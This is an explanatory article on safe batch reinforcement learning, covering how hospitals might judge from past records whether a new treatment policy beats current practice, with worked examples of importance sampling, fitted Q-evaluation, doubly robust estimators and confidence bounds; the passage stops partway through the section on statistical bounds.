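# Safe batch reinforcement learning for high-stakes deployment decisions

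## Choosing a new decision rule from past records

Safe batch reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods for deciding whether records of past decisions justify replacing the current decision rule with a new one that nobody has tried yet. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may arrive much later. "Batch" means that the method learns from a fixed set of records, without new experiments. "Safe" here means only that, with high probability, the method will not replace the current rule with a worse one.

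Suppose a hospital has treated many patients with either a low or a high dose of a drug, and has recorded each patient's dose and whether they survived. An analyst uses these records to propose a new dosing rule that gives the high dose more often than the doctors do. The hospital must decide whether to use it. In a real example, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used one centre's records to learn a rule for giving loop diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, to patients with acute breathlessness (*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*).

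A program learning a game can test a new decision rule by trying it, because losing a game harms no one. In clinical medicine, letting a program explore possibly harmful treatments would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) argue in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. So researchers usually rely on past records alone. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had tested their policies prospectively in humans, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 had used only historical data.

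New decision rules nearly always score well on historical data, so a good score is very little evidence that a rule is better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), a systematic review of intensive-care research, covered 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers. All 36 reported that their algorithms outperformed clinicians on retrospective data, but none showed that patients did better as a result. The review rated all of them at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they evaluated their algorithms.

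A policy's estimated performance can be misleadingly good for several reasons, including confounding and chance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Under standard evaluation, a learned policy for clot-preventing drugs had an estimated improvement of 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward to the scoring raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The study attributes this apparent improvement to confounding, because doctors had reasons for their choices that were also related to how patients fared. Chance matters because estimates of an untried policy's performance are highly variable. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that set out the formal problem, considers it reasonable for users to distrust an estimate without a measure of its accuracy. Steier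 (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

### The vocabulary

A doctor who adjusts a drug during a hospital stay makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. At each decision, the patient's *state* includes blood pressure, laboratory results and doses so far, and the *action* is the dose the doctor gives. The state should contain only what the doctor could have known at that moment, but it is easy to include later information by mistake when working backwards from a complete chart. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists this mistake among the recurring faults of research on heart-support devices.

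The *reward* is a number that scores what follows a decision, such as 1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise. Someone has to choose it, and the choice matters because a poor reward can encourage harmful decisions. A reward for short stays, for example, can favour discharging people too early, as Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Zhao also advises against expressing an absolute clinical prohibition only as a large negative reward, since an optimiser can offset the penalty with gains elsewhere.

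One patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward of that trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(L−1)R_L

Here L is the number of decisions and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. A reward counts in full whenever it comes if γ = 1, but with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third decision adds only 0.81 to the return.

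A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy*, πb, is the one whose decisions produced the records. In a hospital, it is usually the pattern of what the doctors did rather than a written rule. The *candidate policy* is the proposed replacement. A policy's *value*, V(π), is its expected return, the average return the hospital would see if it followed that policy for a very large number of patients. The *baseline* is the value the candidate has to match or beat, normally V(πb).

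A *Markov decision process* consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rule that generates rewards. Its central assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For the hospital, this means that two patients with identical charts today who receive the same dose have the same prospects, however they reached that point.

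Charts are incomplete, so the assumption is often false. Thomas notes that researchers commonly force real problems into this form anyway, so he derives the dissertation's methods for a more general model in which the decision-maker sees only a partial observation of the true state. Even the general model assumes that the process stays the same from one trajectory to the next. If a bacterium has become resistant to an antibiotic since the hospital compiled its records, the methods will overestimate how well that antibiotic works, and adding more old data will not correct the error.

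*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) defines *batch* reinforcement learning, which most recent papers call *offline* reinforcement learning, as developing a policy from a limited number of trajectories that a different policy generated. An online learner that is unsure about the high dose can try it and observe the result, but a batch learner has only the records of doses that patients already received.

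### A running example

Suppose each patient needs just one decision, low dose or high dose, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The return is then the same thing as the reward, and a policy's value is its survival rate. The behaviour policy gives the high dose with probability 0.2. The candidate gives it with probability 0.6. Survival is 0.90 on the high dose and 0.80 on the low dose, so the two values are:

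- behaviour policy: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82
- candidate policy: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86

The candidate would save 40 more patients in every 1,000. (Giving everyone the high dose would do better, at 0.90, but a partial shift makes the later arithmetic more instructive.) The hospital doesn't know any of the true survival rates. It can estimate the baseline of 0.82 by counting survivors in its records, because they come from the behaviour policy. It has never run the candidate, so it can't estimate the 0.86 in the same way.

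For now, suppose also that the doctors chose doses at random, although real doctors take into account how ill the patient is.

### What "safe" means

Write D for the dataset, A for the algorithm that turns data into a policy, and A(D) for the policy it returns. Brunskill (2020), in *Lecture 14*, a Stanford class that builds on Thomas's work, calls a batch algorithm safe if

Pr(V(A(D)) ≥ V(πb)) ≥ 1 − δ

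With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the policy that the algorithm returns is at least V(πb), the value of the behaviour policy. If the user sets δ to 0.05, the algorithm may return a policy worse than current practice at most 5 per cent of the time. The user can also replace V(πb) with any other minimum acceptable value. Brunskill adds that the guarantee should not depend on how well the algorithm's settings are tuned.

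This guarantee is weaker than some others in the field. Steier surveys "probably approximately correct" results, which require the returned policy to be close to the best possible one. A safe algorithm only has to return a policy no worse than the hospital's current one, πb, and it can always do so by returning πb itself.

The probability in the definition is over datasets. If the hospital's last 1,000 patients were drawn afresh many times, about 200 would get the high dose each time, but 185 of them might survive in one draw and only 172 in another, and the algorithm might return a different policy in each case. The definition limits how often such draws lead to a worse policy. Once the hospital has a particular dataset and policy, nothing is random, and the policy's value either reaches 0.82 or it doesn't. Thomas reports that people often misread this, and gives the example of a researcher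 who computes 0.8 as a 95 per cent confidence lower bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher should report exactly that, and would be wrong to say that the performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95.

Thomas also points out a less obvious limitation. The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times it recommends nothing, so a hospital cannot conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a policy recommended by a safe algorithm is an improvement. Suppose an algorithm ignores the records, leaving current practice alone with probability 0.95 and proposing the low dose for everyone, which has a value of 0.80, with probability 0.05. It satisfies the definition at δ = 0.05, yet every change it proposes is for the worse. Safety in this sense is easy to achieve on its own, and Thomas wants an algorithm that is safe and also returns good policies often.

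The definition also does not protect each patient, because value is an average over patients. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes an intervention that helps 60 per cent of a group and harms the other 40 per cent by the same amount. Its average effect is positive, so anyone who maximises the average will adopt it.

The running example has the same problem in a less visible form. Say the candidate moves 400 patients in 1,000 from the low dose to the high dose, and 40 more survive. The switch may have saved 40 people and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 80 who would have died on the low dose and killed 40 who would have lived. Both possibilities fit the survival rates of 0.80 on the low dose and 0.90 on the high dose, and more data of the same kind can't show which is true, because no patient receives both doses. Kallus (2022),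 in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people a change harms. For this switch, the lower limit is zero because the high dose is better on average. The upper limit is the smaller of the share who survive on the low dose (0.80) and the share who die on the high dose (0.10). So the switch harms between 0 and 10 per cent of the patients who undergo it. Recording more about each patient can narrow this range but rarely reduces it to a single value.

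Jin and Egami's method addresses this problem by guaranteeing a limit on the probability that a new individual receives a treatment and ends up worse off than without it. If the limit is α, the expected number harmed among m new people is at most mα. The method applies to a single yes-or-no treatment with a two-valued outcome, and the guarantee holds exactly for data from randomised experiments. The limit can also block a candidate that would raise expected survival. A hospital that would tolerate harm to at most 1 per cent of its patients could not approve the candidate on these survival rates alone, because the possible harm runs to 4 per cent (40 in 1,000). It would therefore forgo 40 expected survivors per 1,000.

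Other papers keep the statistical approach but measure more than the average. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (2023) works with the entire distribution of losses, because the average loss can be small even when losses in the tail are unacceptably large. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives estimates and bounds for quantiles, variance and other features of the return. These methods would reveal a policy that does well for most patients and terribly for a few, but they would not identify who was harmed by the change, which Kallus shows is generally unknowable.

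### From records to a deployment decision

Brunskill breaks the construction of a safe algorithm into three steps. In the *evaluate* step, the algorithm estimates the candidate's value from the records, for instance by giving extra weight to patients whose recorded treatment is more likely under the candidate. In the *bound* step, it turns the estimate into a high-confidence lower bound, which the true value falls below with probability at most δ. In the *improve* step, it searches for a promising candidate and returns it only if its bound reaches the baseline. If the hospital's estimate for the candidate is 0.86 and the lower bound is 0.83, the hospital adopts the new rule. If the bound is instead 0.79, the hospital keeps its current practice and loses the 40 extra survivors because it had too little data to tell a real improvement from luck.

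Researchers disagree about whether these steps are enough to justify deployment. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that the user should define the unacceptable outcome and the tolerable error rate, and that the algorithm should change the policy only when a statistical test rules out that outcome at that error rate. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* takes a more piecemeal approach, in which the new policy should depart from current practice only in situations where the data support a confident improvement. Zhao considers a good result on old records an early finding, and holds that only a prospective test, in which the policy influences new decisions and researchers observe the outcomes, can show that the policy improves care.

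## Estimating the value of an untried policy

Researchers call the evaluate step *off-policy evaluation* because it estimates a candidate policy's value from data that another policy produced. One approach reweights the recorded patients. Another fits a model of how patients respond to each dose and uses it to estimate the candidate's value. Doubly robust estimators start with the model's estimate and correct it using the reweighted patients.

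### Importance sampling

In the running example, the candidate gives the high dose three times as often as the doctors did (0.6 against 0.2), so *importance sampling* counts every high-dose patient three times. The candidate gives the low dose half as often (0.4 against 0.8), so every low-dose patient counts as half a patient. The numbers 3 and 0.5 are *importance weights*. On average, the weighted outcome is

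0.2 × 3 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86

This is exactly the candidate's value, because multiplying by the weight replaces the probabilities of the policy that collected the data with the candidate's. Here, 0.2 × (0.6 / 0.2) = 0.6.

The same swap works for a whole trajectory h. Thomas writes the probability of a trajectory as a long product, made up of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability of each action, and the probability of each reward and next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Everything to do with the patient's illness is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio:

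w(h) = P(h | π) / P(h | πb) = [π(a₁|s₁) / πb(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_L|s_L) / πb(a_L|s_L)]

The hospital can therefore compute w without knowing how the illness progresses. For n trajectories with weights wᵢ and returns Gᵢ, the estimate is

IS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

This estimate is *unbiased*: if the hospital could draw its dataset afresh many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. The proof takes one line, with sums running over all possible trajectories:

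E[wG] = Σ P(h | πb) × [P(h | π) / P(h | πb)] × G(h) = Σ P(h | π) × G(h) = V(π)

The proof requires *overlap*, meaning that in each situation the doctors sometimes took every action the candidate might take. If they had never given the high dose, the records would contain no high-dose patients to count three times, and the estimate would average 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 instead of 0.86. Thomas proves that, when returns can't be negative, a lack of overlap can make the average estimate too low but not too high.

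The proof also assumes that the doctors' true action probabilities are known. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that online shops and music services can easily log these probabilities. A hospital has to estimate them from charts, and errors in those estimates can bias the result.

The importance sampling estimate is right on average, but it can still be far off on a single dataset. Suppose the hospital has only 100 patients and, by chance, 30 of them got the high dose instead of the expected 20. Of those 30, 27 survived, as did 56 of the 70 on the low dose, so the survival rate for each dose exactly matches its true value. The estimate is (3 × 27 + 0.5 × 56) / 100 = 1.09, a survival rate of 109 per cent.

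Thomas shows the same thing on a larger scale, in a simulated task where a program navigates a small grid. He used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random to evaluate a much better one, whose true value was 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the weighted returns matched this to three decimal places, but about 70 per cent of them were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261. Someone with only a handful of trajectories would probably miss the rare large weighted returns and get an estimate far too low. Longer trajectories make this worse, because each further decision multiplies the weight by another ratio.

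### Per-decision and weighted versions

Ordinary importance sampling applies the weight for the whole trajectory to every reward in it. Suppose a patient gets the low dose on Monday and the high dose on Tuesday. The weight for the whole trajectory is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and it applies even to a reward that the patient earned on Monday, which Tuesday's dose can't have affected. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proposed *per-decision importance sampling*, which weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. Monday's reward gets a weight of 0.5 and Tuesday's gets 1.5. Writing ρₜ for the ratio π(aₜ|sₜ) / πb(aₜ|sₜ) at decision t, the formula is

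PDIS = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t−1) × (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ) × Rₜ

where the ratios and rewards are those of trajectory i. The estimate is still unbiased, and it often varies much less. On the same 500,000 grid trajectories, Thomas found that the per-decision estimates ran from about 0.8 to 1.6, instead of from 0 to 68.

The improvement vanishes when the only reward comes at the end, as with survival to discharge, because the last reward must still be given the full weight. A hospital could add intermediate rewards, such as for improving laboratory results, but it would then be estimating something other than survival. In the stroke registry described earlier, adding an intermediate reward also made a spurious improvement look more convincing.

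*Weighted importance sampling* changes what the estimator divides by. It replaces the number of trajectories with the sum of their weights:

WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the unlucky sample of 100 patients, the weights add up to 3 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 125, so the weighted estimate is 109 / 125 = 0.872 instead of 1.09. A weighted estimate is an average of the patients' observed returns, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them.

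The drawback of weighted importance sampling is bias. With a single patient, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving just that patient's return. The expected estimate is then the value of the behaviour policy, as Brunskill (2019) points out in *Lecture 15*. In the running example, the expected estimate is 0.820 with one patient, 0.831 with two and 0.853 with ten, and it approaches the true value of 0.86 as the number grows. An estimator that converges on the true value in this way is *consistent*. With little data, though, weighted importance sampling tends to pull the estimate towards the value of current practice. This underestimates a good candidate, which is a cautious error, but overestimates one that is worse than current practice, which matters a great deal when the aim is to avoid harmful changes.

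Researchers often accept the bias because it can reduce the estimator's overall error. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) explains that mean squared error is variance plus the square of bias, so adding a small bias can lower the error if it greatly reduces the variance. With 1,000 patients in the running example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.032 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.014 for the weighted version. The candidate's true advantage over current practice is 0.04, so the choice of estimator could easily determine whether the hospital can detect it.

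Thomas shows that an earlier weighted per-decision formula, which combines the two ideas, doesn't converge on the candidate's true value because it divides by one grand total of the weights. For example, if rewards aren't discounted and the candidate is identical to the behaviour policy, the formula converges on the true value divided by the number of decisions. Thomas's corrected version divides by a separate sum of weights at each decision.

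### Fitted Q-evaluation

Importance sampling doesn't use the fact that similar patients tend to respond similarly. Estimators that use it by fitting a model of outcomes are called *direct methods*. In the unlucky sample, a direct method would estimate survival as 27/30 = 0.90 on the high dose and 56/70 = 0.80 on the low dose. It would then weight these by the candidate's proportions rather than the sample's, giving 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86, so it doesn't matter that too many patients happened to get the high dose.

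With several decisions, the hospital needs to know the long-term consequences of each dose. The *Q-function* of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed a simple way to estimate it for a fixed candidate, called *fitted Q-evaluation*. They wrote it for costs. With rewards, it goes like this:

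1. Split the trajectories into single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.
2. Start with any guess Q₀, such as zero everywhere.
3. For each step, compute a target: y = r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) × Q₀(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the actions a′ that the candidate might take next. If the stay ended there, the target is just r.
4. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a, and call the result Q₁.
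5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, using each new fit to compute the next targets, until there have been K rounds.
6. Average the final Q over the recorded starting states and over the candidate's actions in them.

Each round carries information back one decision. Suppose the only reward is survival at the end of a five-day stay, with one decision a day. After the first round, the model has learned only how the last day's dose relates to survival. Survival doesn't affect the estimated value of the first day's dose until the fifth round.

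Fitted Q-evaluation differs from reading off the Q-values that a learning algorithm produced while finding the candidate, though the two are easy to confuse. Many such algorithms use the same loop, except that in step 3 they take the highest Q-value over all actions, where fitted Q-evaluation uses the candidate's own action. Taking the highest biases the estimate upward. Suppose both doses have a true value of 0.80 for some kind of patient, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.85. The higher of the two is 0.85 three times out of four, so it averages 0.825. The learner then passes this inflated figure back to the previous day, where taking the highest adds more bias. If the candidate's probabilities are fixed in advance, weighting the estimates by them gives 0.80 on average, which is the true value.

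However, the optimism can return if the hospital derives the candidate policy from the same records it uses for evaluation. A policy that always picks the dose that looks better in those records already takes the maximum of the estimates. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, require a candidate that doesn't depend on the evaluation data, both for importance sampling and for their own method, and the same precaution makes sense here.

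The other weakness is the fitted model itself. Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most

√γ / (1−γ)^(3/2) × [√β × (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) × C / √(1−γ)]

Here ε shrinks as the data grow, and the last term, in which C is the largest possible cost at one step, shrinks as the number of rounds K grows. The coefficient β, which is at least 1, measures how badly the records could under-represent the situations that other policies lead to. The troublesome term is d, which measures how poorly the chosen family of models can represent the targets. Computing the exact targets in step 3 for any function in the family gives a new function, and d is the largest distance from such a new function to the nearest member of the family.

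More data won't reduce d. At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of the brackets is 30, so even with unlimited data, unlimited rounds and β = 1, a d of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.6, compared with a maximum total cost of 10 if C = 1. This is a worst case, and real errors may be much smaller, but the hospital can't easily find out. The ideal case, d = 0, is called *Bellman completeness*. A family that contains the true Q-function can still fail to be complete, because it also has to represent the targets at every round. Le and colleagues say that estimating d is impossible in general, and Steier calls completeness "rarely checkable in practice".

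### Doubly robust estimation

The idea of a doubly robust estimator is to start with the model's prediction and then use importance sampling to estimate how wrong it is. For a single decision, the formula is

DR = V̂(s) + ρ × (r − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂ is the fitted model, V̂(s) is its average over the candidate's actions, and ρ is the importance weight. Suppose the hospital has a crude model that predicts 70 per cent survival on either dose. High-dose patients do better than this by 0.20 and low-dose patients by 0.10, so the estimate averages

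0.70 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.86

The weights have fully corrected a bad model. Now suppose the model is right, but the analyst wrongly believes the doctors gave the high dose 30 per cent of the time. The weights become 2 and 0.57, and ordinary importance sampling would average 0.73. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.86 on average, because a correct model's errors average zero however they are weighted.

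The method is called "doubly" robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. With both the crude model and the wrong weights, the estimate averages 0.83, which is better than either gives alone, but this improvement isn't guaranteed. An unrecorded reason for the doctors' choices would be especially damaging because it can bias both the model and the weights.

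Jiang and Li extended the formula to many decisions by working backwards from the last one:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (Rₜ + γ × DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

DRₜ₊₁ is zero after the final decision, and the value estimate is the average of DR₁ over all trajectories. The model Q̂ can come from fitted Q-evaluation. To keep the estimate unbiased, the hospital must fit Q̂ on different patients from those it uses in the formula, which may mean splitting its records in two.

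Jiang and Li were more interested in reducing variance than in the second chance. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, their formula becomes per-decision importance sampling, and the better the model, the less the estimate depends on which actions the doctors happened to take. Even a perfect model can't remove the randomness in patients' outcomes. In the running example, it would cut the standard error for 1,000 patients from 0.032 to 0.014, and the remaining 0.014 comes from not knowing which patients will survive.

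Thomas and Brunskill's *weighted doubly robust* estimator divides by the sum of the importance weights, which introduces a little bias, as in weighted importance sampling. Their MAGIC estimator also mixes in the model's predictions. It uses importance weights for the early part of a trajectory and the model for the rest, and chooses the mixture with the smallest estimated mean squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier methods.

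The table compares the main families of estimators. The last column gives the standard error in the running example with 1,000 patients, assuming correct weights. The figure for the doubly robust estimator also assumes an accurate model fitted to separate data.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Main assumptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | None | Very high over many decisions | Overlap; correct behaviour probabilities | 0.032 |
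| Per-decision importance sampling | None | Often lower, but no better if the only reward comes last | Same | 0.032 |
| Weighted importance sampling | Towards the behaviour policy's value; fades with more data | Much lower | Same | 0.014 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Unknown size; may persist however much data there is | Usually low | Good coverage; a model family that can represent every round's targets | 0.014 |
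| Doubly robust | None if the weights are correct; fades with more data if only the model is | Depends on the model and the weights | Overlap; correct weights or a correct model | 0.014 |

The running example makes methods that use a model look better than they generally are. It has only one decision and two doses, so the model is just a pair of survival rates, and it is impossible to choose a bad model family.

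### How the estimators compare in tests

In a simulator, researchers can run the candidate policy to find its true value and check estimates against it. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small abstract graphs to an Atari racing game. They varied the amount of data, the number of decisions, the randomness of the environment and the difference between the candidate and the policy that collected the data. They repeated each experiment ten times and ran each candidate 10,000 times to establish its true value.

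No estimator was consistently the best. Even the most reliable, MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10 per cent of the best performer in only 30.0 per cent of the conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 23.7 per cent, and the best version of importance sampling, a weighted per-decision one, in 4.7 per cent.

The difference between the policies sometimes affected the error more than the number of decisions, which many researchers had assumed mattered most. In one comparison, making the trajectories longer increased the error about tenfold, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies increased it about a hundredfold. Voloshin and colleagues also found that doubly robust methods, commonly believed to beat direct ones, often did worse when outcomes were random and data scarce, or when trajectories were long and the analyst had to estimate the behaviour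 policy. The doubly robust methods did much better when the researchers deliberately hid part of the state, which left the direct methods with a badly wrong model.

A hospital has all of these problems at once. Its patients' outcomes are partly random, it has to estimate what its doctors would have done, and its charts are incomplete. Under the study's guidelines, some of these problems favor a direct method and others favor a doubly robust one. A later section covers how to choose between estimators when the policy's true value is unknown.

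In the racing game, which had up to 1,000 decisions and very infrequent rewards, no direct method convincingly beat averaging the recorded returns. Using that average means assuming the candidate policy is exactly as good as current practice, so the direct methods' hours of computation added almost nothing in this case.

These rankings also depend on how researchers set up the test. DOPE, a later benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2021, became a standard. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two of its measures, the accuracy of the estimated values and the loss from choosing the candidate with the highest estimate. An estimator can do well on the second by putting candidates in the right order, even if all its values are far too high. The accuracy of the value matters more to a hospital comparing one candidate with its current practice.

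DOPE took its candidates from successive stages of training, without adding randomness to their actions. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* used more varied and more random candidates, and found that per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were more accurate than on DOPE. This makes sense, because a candidate that sometimes takes the same actions as the behaviour policy has less extreme importance weights.

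Fitted Q-evaluation has also had some very poor results. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to score 20 policies in each of 32 simulated control tasks. The average correlation between the scores and the true returns was 0.01. In 15 tasks the correlation was negative, meaning that policies with higher scores tended to perform worse. The paper attributes these results to overestimation. Adding a penalty to counter it raised the average correlation to 0.37 and reduced the number of tasks with a negative correlation to four. This is a big improvement, but still weak support for a decision about patients.

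Newer modelling techniques have changed the order again. Voloshin and colleagues had found that learning a simulator of the environment and running the candidate in it was among the worst direct methods in complex tasks, because small errors build up from step to step. But *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reported that a learned simulator called an energy-based transition model was now the best method on DOPE by a significant margin. A ranking from 2019 is therefore a poor guide to which estimator to use today, though the trade-offs behind it remain.

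### Avoiding Bellman completeness

A method from July 2026 tries to remove the assumption that makes fitted Q-evaluation so hard to trust. It is the work of van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, and it estimates weights instead of values. The *occupancy ratio* ω(s, a) compares how often a state and action would come up under the candidate, counting later decisions for less, with how often they come up in the records. If patients with low blood pressure on the high dose would make up 6 per cent of the candidate's decisions and make up 2 per cent of the recorded ones, ω is 3. For a process that continues indefinitely with γ below 1, the candidate's value is then

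V(π) = [1 / (1−γ)] × (average of ω(s, a) × r over the recorded decisions)

Each decision gets one weight, so there is no long product of ratios.

The method starts with a guess for ω and improves it in rounds. In each round, it weights the records by the current ω, moves every weighted patient forward by one decision under the candidate policy, and mixes in a share of new patients at their starting states. It then fits a new ω to the result. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the exact version of this update multiplies the discrepancy from the true ratio by at most γ each round. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the discrepancy to less than a tenth of its initial size.

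The update in fitted Q-evaluation also shrinks errors, but those errors are measured on the candidate policy's mix of patients, while the regression minimises errors on the recorded mix. Because of this mismatch, fitting can undo the update's progress. The new method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure discrepancy in both the update and the fit, so the family of models only has to contain a good approximation to the true ω, not to the intermediate estimates.

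This does weaken the assumptions, but the hospital still has to trust that its family contains a good enough ω, and the records still have to cover what the candidate would do. When they don't, a variant of the method counts only the rewards the candidate would earn before its first uncovered action. If rewards can't be negative, the resulting estimate is no higher than the candidate's true value, apart from estimation error, but it can be far lower. If the doctors had never given the high dose, the estimate would be 0.32, the same as with ordinary importance sampling.

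### Asking experts what would have happened

All the methods so far rely on what happened to patients under the treatment they got. A hospital could also ask a clinician or a language model for a *counterfactual annotation*, a judgement of how a patient would probably have fared on the other dose. These annotations may be wrong. For problems with a single decision, *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses them only to improve the model in a doubly robust estimator, and computes the correction term from real outcomes alone. If the behaviour probabilities are known and there is overlap, the estimate remains unbiased however bad the annotations are, and annotation errors affect only its variance.

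The paper, which came out in October 2026, is mainly about which annotations are worth paying for. It derives a condition under which the first annotation for a given kind of patient and treatment does no harm:

(annotator's bias)² ≤ (1 − πb) × [(m + 1)/m × σ² − Δ]

Here πb is the behaviour policy's probability of that treatment, m is the number of real patients available for fitting the model, σ² is the variance of their outcomes, and Δ is how much more the annotations vary than real outcomes do. For the high dose in the running example, πb is 0.2 and σ² is 0.09. With ten real patients and Δ = 0, the first annotation does no harm as long as the annotator's bias is at most 28 percentage points, which is a low standard.

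More annotations are not always better, however. With a bias of 10 percentage points, the formulas of Xiang and colleagues imply that about six annotations would be best, and that 26 or more would be worse than none. Real outcomes have random errors that average out, but a biased annotator makes the same mistake again and again, and eventually the mistake dominates the model. (This calculation treats the high dose on its own. The full method also accounts for interactions between the doses.)

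Choosing annotations in this way, rather than using none, reduced the mean squared error by 20.58 per cent in a simulated clinical problem and by 10.77 per cent in an educational one where a language model supplied the annotations. These gains are useful but modest, and the researchers knew the behaviour probabilities in both cases. If a hospital has to estimate those probabilities from charts, the correction term may no longer cancel the annotators' mistakes, which can then bias the estimate.

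## The case for deploying only with a statistical guarantee

Philip Thomas, Emma Brunskill and their colleagues argue that a hospital should choose the lowest performance it will accept from a new policy and the probability of error it will tolerate. The algorithm must meet both requirements, and it must return no policy if the records don't support a new one at that error rate. They argue that the hospital should not have to rely on an estimate of the policy's value, or on the skill of whoever produced it.

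Thomas writes that reinforcement learning algorithms have a reputation as brittle tools that take expert knowledge and luck to use well, because their results depend on settings such as how far to adjust the policy at each step of learning. The doctors or managers who decide on deployment usually can't tell whether the analyst chose those settings well. The guarantee must therefore hold however the algorithm is tuned. A badly tuned algorithm may fail to find a better policy, but the probability that it returns a worse one is still at most δ.

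### Turning an estimate into a bound

*High-confidence off-policy evaluation* combines the evaluate and bound steps. It takes a set of records, a candidate policy and an error rate δ, and produces a high-confidence lower bound on the candidate's value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, start from importance sampling. Each patient's weighted return, X = wG, is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value, so the task is to bound the mean of X from a sample. *Concentration inequalities* do this by limiting how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean.

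In the running example, X is 3 for a patient who survived on the high dose, 0.5 for one who survived on the low dose, and 0 for anyone who died. Suppose the average is 0.86 and the hospital knows that its baseline is 0.82. It should adopt the candidate only if the lower bound, computed with δ = 0.05, is at least 0.82.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the simplest bound:

lower bound = estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

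The bound assumes that the patients are independent and that X always lies between 0 and a known maximum b, which is 3 here. With 1,000 patients, the margin is 3 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.116, so the bound is 0.744 and the hospital keeps its current practice. With 10,000 patients, the bound is 0.823 and the candidate passes.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of X, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which half the patients have a value of 0 and the other half a value of 3. The real values are less spread out than that. The *empirical Bernstein* bound makes use of this by including the sample standard deviation s, which is about 1.02 in the example:

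lower bound = estimate − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The empirical Bernstein bound makes the same assumptions as Hoeffding's inequality. It also depends on the range b, but divides it by n − 1 instead of √n, so the range matters much less in a large sample. The bound is 0.747 with 1,000 patients and 0.830 with 10,000.

The third bound comes from *Student's t-test*:

lower bound = estimate − t × s / √n

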